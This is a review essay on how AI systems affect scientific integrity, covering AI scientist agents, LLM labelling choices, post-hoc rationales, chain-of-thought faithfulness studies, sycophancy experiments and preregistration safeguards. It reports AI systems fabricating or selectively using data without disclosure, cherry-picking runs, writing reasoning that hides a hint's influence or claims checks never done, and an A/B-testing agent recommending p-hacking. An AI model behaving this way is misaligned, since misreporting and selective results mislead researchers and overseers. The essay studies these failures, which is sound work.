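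But both systems sometimes used only part of the data or made up their own, and did not always mention this in the paper. Luo and colleagues had flipped at least 20% of the test labels, so accuracy should not have gone much above 80%. In four of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported accuracy between 97% and 100%.

Readers would struggle to notice these faults. An LLM that saw only the finished papers detected them with 51% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%. When it also saw the logs and code, its accuracy rose to 74%, but it wrongly flagged 30% of the projects without the fault.

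Both systems are old by the standards of late 2026, and nobody appears to have repeated the score reversal on newer ones. Other checks have had mixed results. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes the InnovationEval case study, in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents disclosed this only in passing or not at all, although their logs showed that they were aware of the selection. Little of the claimed improvement remained without this improper selection.

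*Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined logs from 119 agent runs. In one task, agents tried to make a small language model train faster. Only 16% of the experiments they interpreted as improvements had beaten the run's best result so far, but they built later experiments on 91% of these supposed improvements. The agents were therefore misjudging their own results during the research, before anyone else read them.

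The best contrary evidence comes from Kirgis and colleagues, whose agent dropped attractive claims when its experiments failed. Seven of the 11 collaborators who answered the question had expected it to p-hack or cherry-pick. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) also audited logs from newer systems, including Kosmos, but it tested whether auditors could find planted errors, not how often the systems select results. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (August 2026), the steps that current systems most often omit include disclosing every test and fixing the main comparison in advance.

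### When an LLM labels the data

Researchers who use an LLM to label text can also influence the result through their choice of model and prompt, which changes the data. Suppose a political scientist wants to know whether Conservative manifestos in Britain take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and has an LLM label each sentence as left or right. Changing the model or rewording the prompt will change some labels, which may make a significant difference between the parties appear or disappear.

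Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, use the term "LLM hacking" for any case where such a choice leads to a wrong conclusion, whether or not the researcher intended it. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from social science with 18 models and five to seven prompts per task. Then they tested 2,361 hypotheses and compared each conclusion with the one drawn from human labels.

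The larger models led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time and the smallest about 50%. These rates give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference, so a researcher who always answered "no difference" would also be wrong 50% of the time. The most common error was missing a real difference. The error rate was about 5% for detecting humour but over 65% for some models on political ideology. It was close to 70% when the p-value was near 0.05, though some of those errors matter little because a change from 0.04 to 0.06 hardly alters the evidence.

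Deliberate manipulation was easy. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases and reversed its direction in 68.3%. Someone trying to cheat could choose from roughly 100 combinations, including very small models that a careful reviewer might question. The models were from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably make fewer labelling errors. Careful prompting is less likely to reduce the risk, since the choice of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk.

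Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, studied p-hacking in which a researcher keeps adjusting an LLM's prompt and settings until the wanted result appears. They used two tasks in which they knew the claim was false. In one, the researcher wants to show that AI wrote some of a set of peer reviews, but the reviews date from 2020, before LLMs were widely available. In the other, she wants to show that a diet programme made people eat less on the second of two days, but there was no programme. The authors tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models.

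An attempt counted as successful if the LLM attributed at least 3% of the reviews to AI, or picked the second day as lower in calories in at least 53% of cases. Both thresholds are low. With 100 pairs of days, an LLM that guessed at random would reach 53% almost a third of the time, and a statistically significant result would need 59%. An AI detector that wrongly flagged 3% of human-written reviews would reach the threshold for reviews even if AI had written none of them. The 3% could still mislead readers if the researcher reported it as a discovery without mentioning the detector's error rate.

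## Explanations that AI systems write after the answer

A researcher who finds a significant result by searching for one still has to explain why anyone should have expected it. In *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, Novy-Marx and Velikov (2025) had an LLM write several such explanations for each result.

### Several theories for every pattern

The two finance professors looked for accounting figures that predict which shares will do well. They worked in this order:

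1. They combined items from company accounts, and yearly changes in those items, into 31,460 candidate predictors.
2. They dropped duplicates and predictors with too few companies or less than 30 years of data, which left 17,074.
3. For each predictor, they sorted companies into groups by its value and compared the returns of the top and bottom groups. The difference was statistically significant for 7,102 predictors under the first way of sorting, and for 640 after three stricter ones.
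4. They adjusted for six factors already known to affect returns, which left 183. Then they compared these with more than 200 published predictors, and 96 still added something.
5. GPT-3.5 gave each survivor a name.
6. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the statistical report on each one and wrote three versions of a paper, each with a different theory of why the predictor works.

The data mining took about a day of computing, and writing the 288 papers took minutes. The published version, *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship* (2026), has 95 predictors. According to Penn State's *AI can mass-produce finance research papers indistinguishable from human work*, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote four papers on each predictor, or 380 in about 12 hours. Novy-Marx and Velikov assigned the theories for three of the four papers: investors absorb information slowly, returns reflect companies' production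 decisions, and returns reflect households' consumption. The LLM could choose the theory for the fourth.

Each AI-generated paper presents its theory as a prediction, which is HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known) even if every statistic is correct. Papers with different theories report the same results, so the results seem to confirm several predictions that nobody made. Novy-Marx and Velikov were open about this and credited the papers to a fictitious "I. M. Harking".

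The prompts also contained no instruction to mention the search. If none of the 17,074 predictors worked, about 850 would still pass the first test by chance. The later filters are much stricter, but a reader of a single paper can't tell how many candidates went into them.

The names and theories given to the surviving predictors depend little on what the predictors measure. At least 59 of the 96 are yearly changes in either common stock or long-term debt issuance, divided by various other figures. Many of these are probably the same pattern in different forms, yet each has its own name and set of theories. GPT-3.5 named the change in common stock divided by receivables "Inventory Adjusted Cash Flow", although it involves neither inventory nor cash flow.

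Human theorists may not do much better. Novy-Marx and Velikov cite a 2024 working paper by Andrew Chen, Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Tom Zimmermann, which compared predictors from peer-reviewed articles with those found by data mining alone. Both kinds kept only about half of their predictive power on later data, so the theories in the articles seem to have added little. Referees often insist on an "economic story" anyway, which an LLM can now write on request.

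The 2025 working paper by Novy-Marx and Velikov includes no blind test of whether readers can tell the AI-generated papers from human work, although Penn State called them indistinguishable in a headline. The researchers still planned to check the citations, some of which were invented, and were considering asking finance professors whether the theories made sense.

### Does the reasoning produce the answer?

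Claude had the results in front of it when it wrote these theories, so they were openly after the fact. The reasoning that a model writes before its answer, known as a chain of thought, is harder to judge, because the answer may already be fixed before the model writes the reasoning that appears to lead to it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that researchers could read a model's final answer from its internal activity before the model had written any reasoning. When they altered that activity to push the model towards a wrong answer, the model sometimes wrote false premises to support that answer.

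One check is to cut the reasoning off partway and ask for the answer immediately. If the answer is the same, the remaining steps probably didn't matter. But as *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) points out, reasoning written after the conclusion can still be faithful, meaning it gives the real reasons. For example, someone who sees at a glance that a number is even can still correctly explain how she knew.

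The standard test of faithfulness looks for a cause that the reasoning leaves out. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a recent version:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is C".
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, count the hint as the cause.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

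Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They planted cues such as a suggested answer or a pattern in the positions of the correct answers. The cues changed the models' answers, but the explanations gave other reasons. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two early reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answer 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

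### Justifying two opposite answers

Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of ordinary questions, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" A model that answers no to both has contradicted itself, so at least one of its arguments must be wrong.

For example, when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts.

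Arcuschin and colleagues tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs of questions, with ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general lean towards yes or no on that type of question. The share of unfaithful pairs was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

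Claude 3.7 Sonnet did far better on this test than on the planted hints, but the two rates measure different things. The hint test counts only answers that a hint changed, while this test counts all pairs and misses any bias that doesn't produce a contradiction.

The wording of a question might also change which facts a model recalls, even if the model has no preferred answer. This could explain many of the contradictions, since in about half of the unfaithful pairs the facts changed but the type of argument did not. But in a median of 18% of the unfaithful pairs, the model used the same facts and changed only the argument, as Gemini did with the salt flat. Those cases look much more like post-hoc justification.

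### Newer reasoning models

Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, on 498 questions with hints. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Young used two methods to measure how often the models acknowledged the hints. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning showed that the answer depended on the hint. The second counted any reasoning that contained certain key phrases as acknowledgement and sent the rest to three LLM judges.

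| What the hint claimed | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Key phrases, then three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
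| All hints | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% by Claude's judgement. The professor's row is the most relevant to research assistants. The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but in almost half the cases Claude did not find that the reasoning relied on the professor's opinion. A reader could see the professor mentioned and still think the model had reached the answer independently.

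These rates depend heavily on the set-up. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, about twice its score in 2025, which Young attributes partly to more explicit hints. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. Young thinks the models suppress the information, but the task was only to choose an option, so a short answer might leave out all the reasons.

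Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested a situation closer to a researcher's use of an AI agent. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, along with the user's own view, either stated directly or implied by emails, notes or browsing history. This information appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's output, as it would if an agent had opened the user's files.

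Depending on the condition, 43% to 58% of answers took the user's side. All 15 models were less likely to record a decision to tailor the answer when they had to infer the user's view, and also when the view came through a tool. When both were true, DeepSeek V4 Pro followed the user's view without recording the decision in about 25% of cases. Some of these answers might have taken that side anyway, since the researchers required only that the model had not committed to a side when it had no cue about the user's view. Still, a scientist who lets an agent read her notes could get a proposal that suits her expectations, with no record of why.

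Telling the models to state how each source had shaped the answer did not reliably help. It narrowed the difference between tools and user messages for seven models and widened it for four. For some of the seven, the difference narrowed only because the models left out more when the view was in the user's message.

### Asking the model why

A user can also ask a model to explain its answer afterwards, but the explanation may not give the real cause. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations by editing the prompt and running the model again. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code. In 26 of 30 attempts, it answered that a function called with the numbers 10 and 2 would return values from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the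 model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts, which showed that the misleading names were the main cause.

The researchers then trained models to predict how such edits would change the models' own behaviour. The training helped, but a different model trained on the same data predicted equally well, so there was no sign that a model has special access to its own reasons. This comparison used two small models, and larger ones might differ. Training models to write open-ended explanations had mixed results. The explanations helped weak LLMs predict the model's behaviour, but they were specific, confident and often wrong, so they misled strong LLMs.

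### When the reasoning does real work

A model can also use its chain of thought to work out the answer. In a long calculation, it may need to write down each intermediate result and use it in the next step. Such reasoning can fail to mention a hint in the prompt and still carry out the computation that the answer depends on. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes from the prompt to the answer, one through the written reasoning and one that bypasses it.

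There is decent evidence that a model's reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to perform well. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful in these cases, including *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* by Scott Emmons and colleagues. Gema and colleagues acknowledge that their results might not apply to tasks that require such reasoning, because a model can adopt a user's opinion without much step-by-step work.

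In their experiment on an easy task, the reasoning added little to GPT-5.6-Luna's ability to detect which answers followed the user's view. Given one answer that did and one that didn't, it would rank them correctly about 72% of the time without the reasoning. Adding the reasoning improved this by one or two percentage points when the view was in the user's message, and by no detectable amount when it came through a tool.

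A model's explanation can also be unreliable when the problem is hard. Arcuschin and colleagues also gave models problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single example that failed, then claimed that "careful examination" had ruled out every other case. The final answer was correct, but the response contained no such examination. Models trained to reason at length made unsupported claims like this less often than ordinary models from the same three companies.

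### What a motivation section is worth

None of these experiments tested research proposals, but writing a proposal's "motivation" section seems closer to the easy tasks. Although planning an experiment may require step-by-step reasoning, an LLM that has already named the method can write a reason for using it without any intermediate steps that could go wrong.

A proposal's motivation section is also a poor guide to why the generator produced that idea rather than another. Si and colleagues told their LLM not to repeat its earlier ideas, so some ideas might exist mainly because the LLM had already used the obvious ones, and a motivation section would be unlikely to mention that. A persuasive motivation may also have helped a proposal win the generator's tournament, whether or not it was true. A researcher would learn more about what produced an idea by rerunning the generator with a paper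 removed or an instruction changed.

A motivation written afterwards can still be right, but a convincing one should raise a reader's confidence only if good proposals have one more often than bad proposals do. Suppose one proposal in ten would work. If 80% of the good proposals and 20% of the bad ones came with a convincing motivation, finding one would raise the probability that a proposal works from 10% to 31%. If an LLM can write one for 95% of the good proposals and 90% of the bad ones, the probability rises only to 10.5%.

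These percentages are invented, but the second pair is probably closer to the truth for current LLMs. Claude produced a theory for every predictor it received, LLM judges gave sensible reasons for novelty scores that were no better than guesses, and Claude Code said a hypothesis was supported when its estimates had barely changed.

Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is more useful for discounting an answer than for certifying it. The same is true of a proposal's motivation section. Reviewers have good reason to reject a proposal if that section contains a contradiction or a false claim about an existing method, but a smooth argument gives them only weak reason to accept it. Novy-Marx and Velikov suggest judging a theory partly by the new predictions it makes, beyond the result it was written to explain. Researchers can then test those predictions on fresh data.

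## How people use AI assistants in research: experiments, usage records and surveys

Researchers whose AI assistant keeps agreeing with them may stop feeling the need to test its explanations on fresh data. The experiments on AI analysts can't show whether this happens, or how often real users ask for a particular result, because research teams wrote all the prompts. The evidence on people comes from a few experiments, companies' records of what users typed, and surveys, and it is more limited than the evidence on models.

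### A guessing game with a chatbot

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Most people guessed something like "even numbers going up by two" and proposed sets that fitted their guess, such as 8-10-12. These sets followed the rule, so people grew surer of their guess. But the rule was that the numbers increase, and proposing 3-7-50 would have shown them that their guess was too narrow.

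Testing only cases that fit a guess is often sensible. Someone looking for the one drug in hundreds that works will learn most by trying the drugs she expects to work. The strategy fails when the guess is narrower than the true rule, because every case that fits the guess also fits the rule, so none of these tests can show that the guess is wrong.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, let a chatbot choose the sets instead. They recruited 557 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. This time the rule was that all three numbers must be even. Everyone first saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the guess was to be right. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, then showed a new set, and the participant guessed and rated again. After one more set, the participant gave a final guess and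 rating. There were five versions of the chatbot:

| Version | How the chatbot chose the sets | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | From a prepared list of random even numbers | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | To follow the rule but break the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | No instruction, except to praise the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| Confirming | To follow the rule and fit the participant's guess | 8.4% |
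| Default | No instruction | 5.9% |

People who used the default chatbot found the rule one-fifth as often as people who saw random sets, yet their confidence rose by 5.4 points on average. Confidence rose by 9.5 points with the confirming chatbot and fell by 20.6 points with the disconfirming one. It fell by 56.8 points among people who saw random sets, which was reasonable because seven in ten of them still had the wrong rule.

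The gap between random sets and the default chatbot is convincing, with a 95% interval of 13 to 34 percentage points. More people left the random group early (16% gave no final rating, compared with 2% in the confirming group), but even if all of them had failed, about a quarter of the group would still have found the rule. The evidence for the other differences is weaker. People using the default chatbot did worse than those using the disconfirming one, but the difference was only just significant (p = 0.043 in a one-sided test). Results for the confirming and disconfirming versions did not differ significantly.

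Random sets also seem to have helped more than sets chosen to contradict the participant. If someone guesses "goes up by two", the set 2-8-14 rules that out but still fits "goes up by the same amount each time". A random set such as 40-6-18 rules out both. A scientist who asks an AI to argue against her hypothesis may therefore learn less than she would from data chosen without regard to it.

Users of the agreeable chatbot did at least as well as users of the default one, so praise did no visible extra harm. The choice of examples seems to be what misled people.

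### Why agreement misleads even careful people

Batista and Griffiths explain the result with a model in which the user makes only one mistake. She has seen some data, d₀, and gives each hypothesis h a probability p(h | d₀). She tells the chatbot one hypothesis, h*, and is more likely to name a hypothesis the more probable she thinks it. The chatbot then shows her an example, d₁, of the kind she would see if h* were true. She mistakes this for a fair sample of the world and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. Averaged over the hypotheses she might have named and the examples she might have received, her new belief is

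E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀),

which is where she started.

Suppose 100 researchers think that explanations A and B are equally likely, and A is true. Fifty mention A to a chatbot and fifty mention B. The chatbot gives each researcher evidence that is four times as likely under the explanation she mentioned as under the other, so she becomes 80% sure of it. All 100 are now more confident, but the average probability they give to A is still 50%. Evidence sampled from the world would have moved the group towards A.

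These researchers can go wrong without being vain or stubborn, because they don't know how the chatbot chose its evidence. The listeners in Yudkowsky's coin example have the same problem, but the speaker there pushes them all towards believing in heads. The chatbot offers evidence that fits each user's guess, so two scientists with opposite hunches could both consult it and each become more certain of their own.

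A five-minute game played for $1.10 differs greatly from a research project. The players saw only two new sets and couldn't propose their own, whereas a scientist who doubts her assistant can run an experiment. Newer chatbots may also choose better examples. Gunsilius and colleagues cite work by Owen Queen and James Zou, who found that most published findings about LLMs weaken or disappear within 15 months. The mathematical argument will last longer because it applies to any assistant, human or AI, that picks evidence to suit the user.

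### Certainty and trust

Other experiments have found that agreeable chatbots make people surer of themselves. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had people talk live with a chatbot about their conflicts with others. A sycophantic chatbot raised people's ratings of how right they had been by about one point on the study's scale and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by half a point. People also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

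Batista and Griffiths report that Steve Rathje and colleagues found a similar effect on opinions. After brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot, people held more extreme views, felt more certain of them, and rated themselves as more intelligent.

None of these experiments studied working scientists. Scientists have training and critical colleagues, and some would surely have tried an odd number in Wason's game. But trained psychologists have admitted to leaving out outcome measures, so training does not fully protect them. Scientists may also like agreement as much as anyone, since the scientists in Bao and colleagues' study favoured AI hypotheses that resembled their own.

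A researcher who can choose between several assistants will probably return to the one whose answers she rates highest, which in these experiments was the sycophantic one.

### What Meta's experimenters asked for

People who run A/B tests at Meta have openly asked an AI agent to find significant results. These tests show two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compare how the groups behave. Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026) describe the agent they built to help with this work in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*.

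The system was designed so that people could trust its numbers. The LLM chooses which procedures to run and in what order, but ordinary code calculates every number in the tables and charts. The code also blocks the report if a section is empty or a table doesn't come from a real analysis. The LLM therefore has little opportunity to invent a result.

A person can p-hack even when every number is correct, by choosing which ones to calculate. One user asked whether the treatment effect was significant in any seven-day period. Another noticed that the result would become significant without a certain date, and asked the agent to look for "any valid reasons we can justify removing this date". Such requests occasionally succeeded, and in some sessions the agent recommended p-hacking techniques, such as removing days with unfavourable readings.

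Searching a test's results for a good week raises the risk of a false positive. A four-week test contains 22 seven-day periods. If the new version of the product makes no difference and the four separate weeks are independent, there is a 19% chance that at least one of them will be statistically significant. The other 18 periods overlap with these weeks and raise the chance further. In practice, many of the same users return each week, so the weeks are not fully independent and the risk is probably somewhat lower.

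The request about the date is a clear case of post-hoc justification because the user had already decided what to remove and wanted a reason. Removing a date can still be right. The same agent once investigated a strange metric and found within ten minutes that the system counted it twice on days when versions of the experiment changed. Excluding those days would correct an error. The bias comes from looking for errors only on days that hurt the result, much as the pro-immigration agent questioned an unfavorable regression while its opponent accepted a similar one.

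Daley and colleagues don't report how often users made such requests or how often the agent went along with them. The requests may be rare, since fetching results made up 45% of the agent's use, checks on an experiment's health 20%, and questions about what a metric measures 15%. It is also unclear whether people p-hack more than they did when they had to ask a human analyst, but they can do it faster. Searching through metrics and time periods used to take an analyst hours, and each new look now takes seconds.

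The agent, though, leaves a better record than a conversation at an analyst's desk. Meta now audits completed sessions for searches across metrics or dates, exclusions made after seeing the results, and attempts to extend a test that is already running. Those audits could eventually show how often these practices occur.

### What academic scientists ask for

Companies' usage records mainly show which tasks academic scientists bring to AI. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 people on a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. Scientists often asked the AI what to investigate when they were exploring a new direction, but when they were developing a specific research question, they typically supplied the idea and asked the AI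 to refine or evaluate it.

Sycophancy is probably a greater risk when scientists bring their own ideas than when they ask an AI to suggest topics, because their ideas give the AI more to agree with and usually indicate which answer they hope for. Batista and Griffiths's participants similarly stated their guess before the chatbot chose its next example.

The scientists followed up on the AI's output after about a third of requests, and more often when the task needed more scientific expertise. They may have checked other outputs too, since reading a cited paper or rerunning code leaves no trace in the chat. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) draws on even more data, 207,000 research sessions, to examine how use varies between fields and tasks. A study of selective reporting would still need to compare even a complete chat log with the scientist's finished paper to see which of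 the analyses she requested were left out.

Scientists can also report results selectively without knowing it. In interviews for *Atlas* (2026), which is about making sense of long agent runs, researchers said that agents made important choices about a project's direction without pointing them out. One described a point where the agent could have made five different decisions and simply picked one. He considered this choice "a matter of taste" and thought the agent lacked taste.

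If the agent picked that option because it gave the best p-value, a researcher who never saw the other four could report the result in good faith. Asking her whether she had p-hacked would not reveal the selection, because she would truthfully say no.

Everyone in the interviews said they delegated more when they could see that an agent's decisions served their question, and less when they couldn't. After a bad experience, the researcher who complained about taste became less willing to give agents long tasks. These are self-reports, though, and a hidden choice is less likely to feel like a bad experience if the user likes the result.

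### Surveys of researchers

Anthropic's survey of 1,260 social scientists is the best source on who uses coding agents, although its sample is not representative. The researchers recruited people by email for a study that offered paid Claude accounts, which probably attracted those already curious about AI. However, the respondents were fairly similar to an earlier group that had received a more general invitation.

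One in five used a coding agent more than once a week. The share was 39% among economists, 25% among political scientists and 6% in public health. Nearly all agent users (97%) used AI to write code for data analysis, so many of them already use agents at the stage where p-hacking happens.

Over the previous six months, agent users had posted about 75% more working papers than other researchers in the same discipline and career stage. They had also started about 10% more empirical projects and sent out more grant proposals, but showed no clear increase in journal submissions. Agents may be more helpful for starting a paper than for finishing one, or the extra papers may not have reached journals yet. The researchers acknowledge that early adopters may also have been more productive to begin with.

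Extra working papers could improve the literature or make it worse. Researchers often leave null results unpublished because writing them up takes weeks and journals may reject them. If an agent reduces this to a day, more null results could appear and the literature would become less selective. But it would become more selective if researchers instead used the agent to find something significant in the same data. The survey data include the number of papers but not their contents.

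The respondents were somewhat uneasy. On a ten-point scale, 88% rated their optimism above 5 that AI would make social scientists more productive at writing publishable papers, but 70% were more optimistic about this than about AI improving the social sciences.

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. They said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, which they mostly spent on more research. They also reported a backlog of untested hypotheses, spending a lot of time checking AI output, and a shift towards safer questions. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, reports that nearly half of the surveyed scientists said this backlog was growing, and describes it as a gap between what scientists can predict and what they can validate.

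A backlog of untested hypotheses is not a sign of post-hoc justification, because nobody has yet claimed support for them. The danger depends on how scientists choose and test them. A laboratory scientist with 50 hypotheses and time to test five may pick those with the most persuasive rationales, but an LLM can write persuasive rationales for all 50. If suitable data already exist, an agent can test all 50 in an afternoon. At the usual 5% threshold, two or three would be significant by chance even if all were false, and each would come with a rationale written before the test.

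Such a paper could honestly say that the hypothesis came first. It would still mislead readers if it left out the other 49.

### More papers from the same data

The warning signs are clearer in health research. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) has collected health data for decades, and anyone can download it. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles* (2025), Tulsi Suchak and colleagues searched for papers that used NHANES to link a single factor, such as one blood measurement, to a single health condition. They found 341 from the previous decade. About four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, but 190 appeared in just over nine months of 2024.

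Papers of this kind are easy to produce from a template. A dataset with 100 possible factors and 20 conditions allows 2,000 papers, each testing one factor against one condition, and about 100 would report a significant link even if no real links existed. This can happen without p-hacking. If 2,000 researchers each run one test and only those with a significant result publish, the literature will look the same as if one person had run all 2,000 tests and published only the significant results.

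Suchak and colleagues also found signs of selection within the papers. Researchers had used limited ranges of years or subsets of participants without a clear justification when more data were available, and had not accounted for the risk of false discoveries. This is stronger evidence of post-hoc choices than the number of papers is. Some exclusions may have ordinary explanations, since a survey may not measure everything every year.

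The role of AI is less certain. The surge came at about the time LLMs became widely available, and LLMs are well suited to filling in a template. But paper mills, businesses that produce papers for paying authors, could have grown without LLMs. The timing suggests that LLMs contributed, but it doesn't show how many of the 190 papers involved one.

Submissions are also growing outside health research. On October 1, 2026, the preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. It explained in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and that its moderators were seeing more thin papers on narrow topics. Times Higher Education reported that submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, so a few very prolific authors probably don't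 account for most of the growth.

Brown (2026), in *Using AI gives researchers a career boost*, reports on an analysis of 42 million articles, which found that scientists who adopt AI publish more, receive more citations and advance faster. As with the working papers, this may be because ambitious scientists were the first to adopt AI. The analysis also suggests that AI may be narrowing the range of questions that attract attention and funding.

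None of these totals shows that researchers are choosing conclusions first. The number of papers on a preprint server could double because researchers ran twice as many planned tests, or because they searched through 20 independent analyses, which in the earlier worked example cut the share of correct findings from 64% to 14%. A thin paper can also be an honest report of one planned test of a minor question.

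Signs of selection inside papers are more informative. If researchers keep trying analyses until one is significant, their p-values should bunch just below 0.05. Gunsilius and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-6-Luna's repeated analyses of the minimum-wage data. Researchers could look for it in papers written with and without AI, but comparing them would be difficult because researchers who disclose their use of AI may be more careful than those who hide it.

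### The missing trial

No completed randomised trial appears to have measured whether AI assistance makes scientists report their results more selectively. Anthropic's survey is the first stage of a larger study that includes a randomised experiment, in which some researchers receive access to Claude Code. That experiment was still running in May 2026 and mainly concerns productivity, although the study team also plans to assess whether the content of the work changes. *Who's aligned to whom?* (October 2026), a report for Anthropic by Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin, examines the closely related question of how AI agents shape experts' judgement calls in research.

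A trial of selective reporting could give scientists null data, which contain no real effect, give a randomly chosen half of them an AI agent, and record every analysis that anyone runs. The organisers could then compare how often each group reports an effect. They could also check whether people report a more favourable result than their typical analysis produced, and whether they disclose their other analyses. Null data would avoid the main weakness of the surveys and paper counts because the organisers would know the right answer.

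It is hard to predict which group would do better. Scientists with an agent could search much further, and the Meta records suggest that some would. But a good agent might restrain them. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, openly declined to lead with the most statistically compelling result on the minimum wage, and a scientist working alone has nobody to warn her against doing so. A scientist with an agent could still ignore its warning and copy the smallest p-value into her paper, and there is no good estimate of how many would.

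## Tests of safeguards against choosing the result

An agent's warning protects readers only if the scientist passes it on, so researchers have looked for safeguards that don't depend on her doing so. Some safeguards restrict the search before it starts, and others estimate afterwards how much the search affected the result.

### Registering a plan when the analysis takes minutes

Ordinary preregistration works well when the data don't exist yet. If the data are already on a researcher's computer, an agent can run 100 analyses in 15 minutes, and she can then "preregister" the one that worked. The time stamp shows when she filed the plan, but not whether she had already run the analysis.

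Studies in which an LLM labels the data have the same weakness, because the researcher can try out prompts on the model before registering one. Thomas and colleagues therefore proposed in June 2026 that researchers register their plans for a model that nobody can use yet:

1. The researcher settles on a prompt, settings and a statistical test using current models.
2. She registers all of these, along with a rule for which future models are eligible.
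3. She waits for a company to release the first eligible model.
4. She runs the registered procedure on that model and reports the result.

A test of the idea used the two false claims, one about AI-written peer reviews from 2020 and the other about a diet programme that never took place. Each combination of prompt and settings that produced a false claim on one model was tried on the next model released. The false claim disappeared in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diets. The experiment was itself registered on March 25, 2026. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later, and six of the seven combinations that had produced a false claim on the previous model did not do so on Grok 4.20.

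The protocol removes most of the benefit of searching, but the researcher still gets one fresh attempt, which can succeed by luck. In the published diet results, 44 of 184 usable runs (24%) reached the threshold for a false claim. Among combinations that had worked on the previous model, 27% worked again, so the earlier search gave the researcher almost no advantage. False claims still succeed about a quarter of the time, which is far too often, because the threshold is low and the protocol does not raise it.

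The main drawback is the wait, which would have averaged about two weeks during the study period. Real effects were about as likely to reappear on the next model as on a second run of the same one. A cheater gained only a little by choosing the most promising combination to register, since at least 60% of false claims still disappeared. Restricting the plan to one company's models lowered this to 50% in the worst case, although some of those samples were very small. A researcher could also register several plans and publish only the one that worked, unless readers can see all her registrations.

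This protocol is for studies that use an LLM as a measuring instrument. It would not help much when an AI analyst has found a chance pattern in a fixed dataset, because a newer model running the same regression on the same data would get the same coefficient.

### Deciding in advance what counts as support

A plan can specify every regression without specifying how to reach a verdict from the estimates. This happened with Claude Code, whose verdicts changed far more than its estimates. Writing a decision rule in advance takes a few minutes, and two people who apply it to the same estimates have to reach the same verdict.

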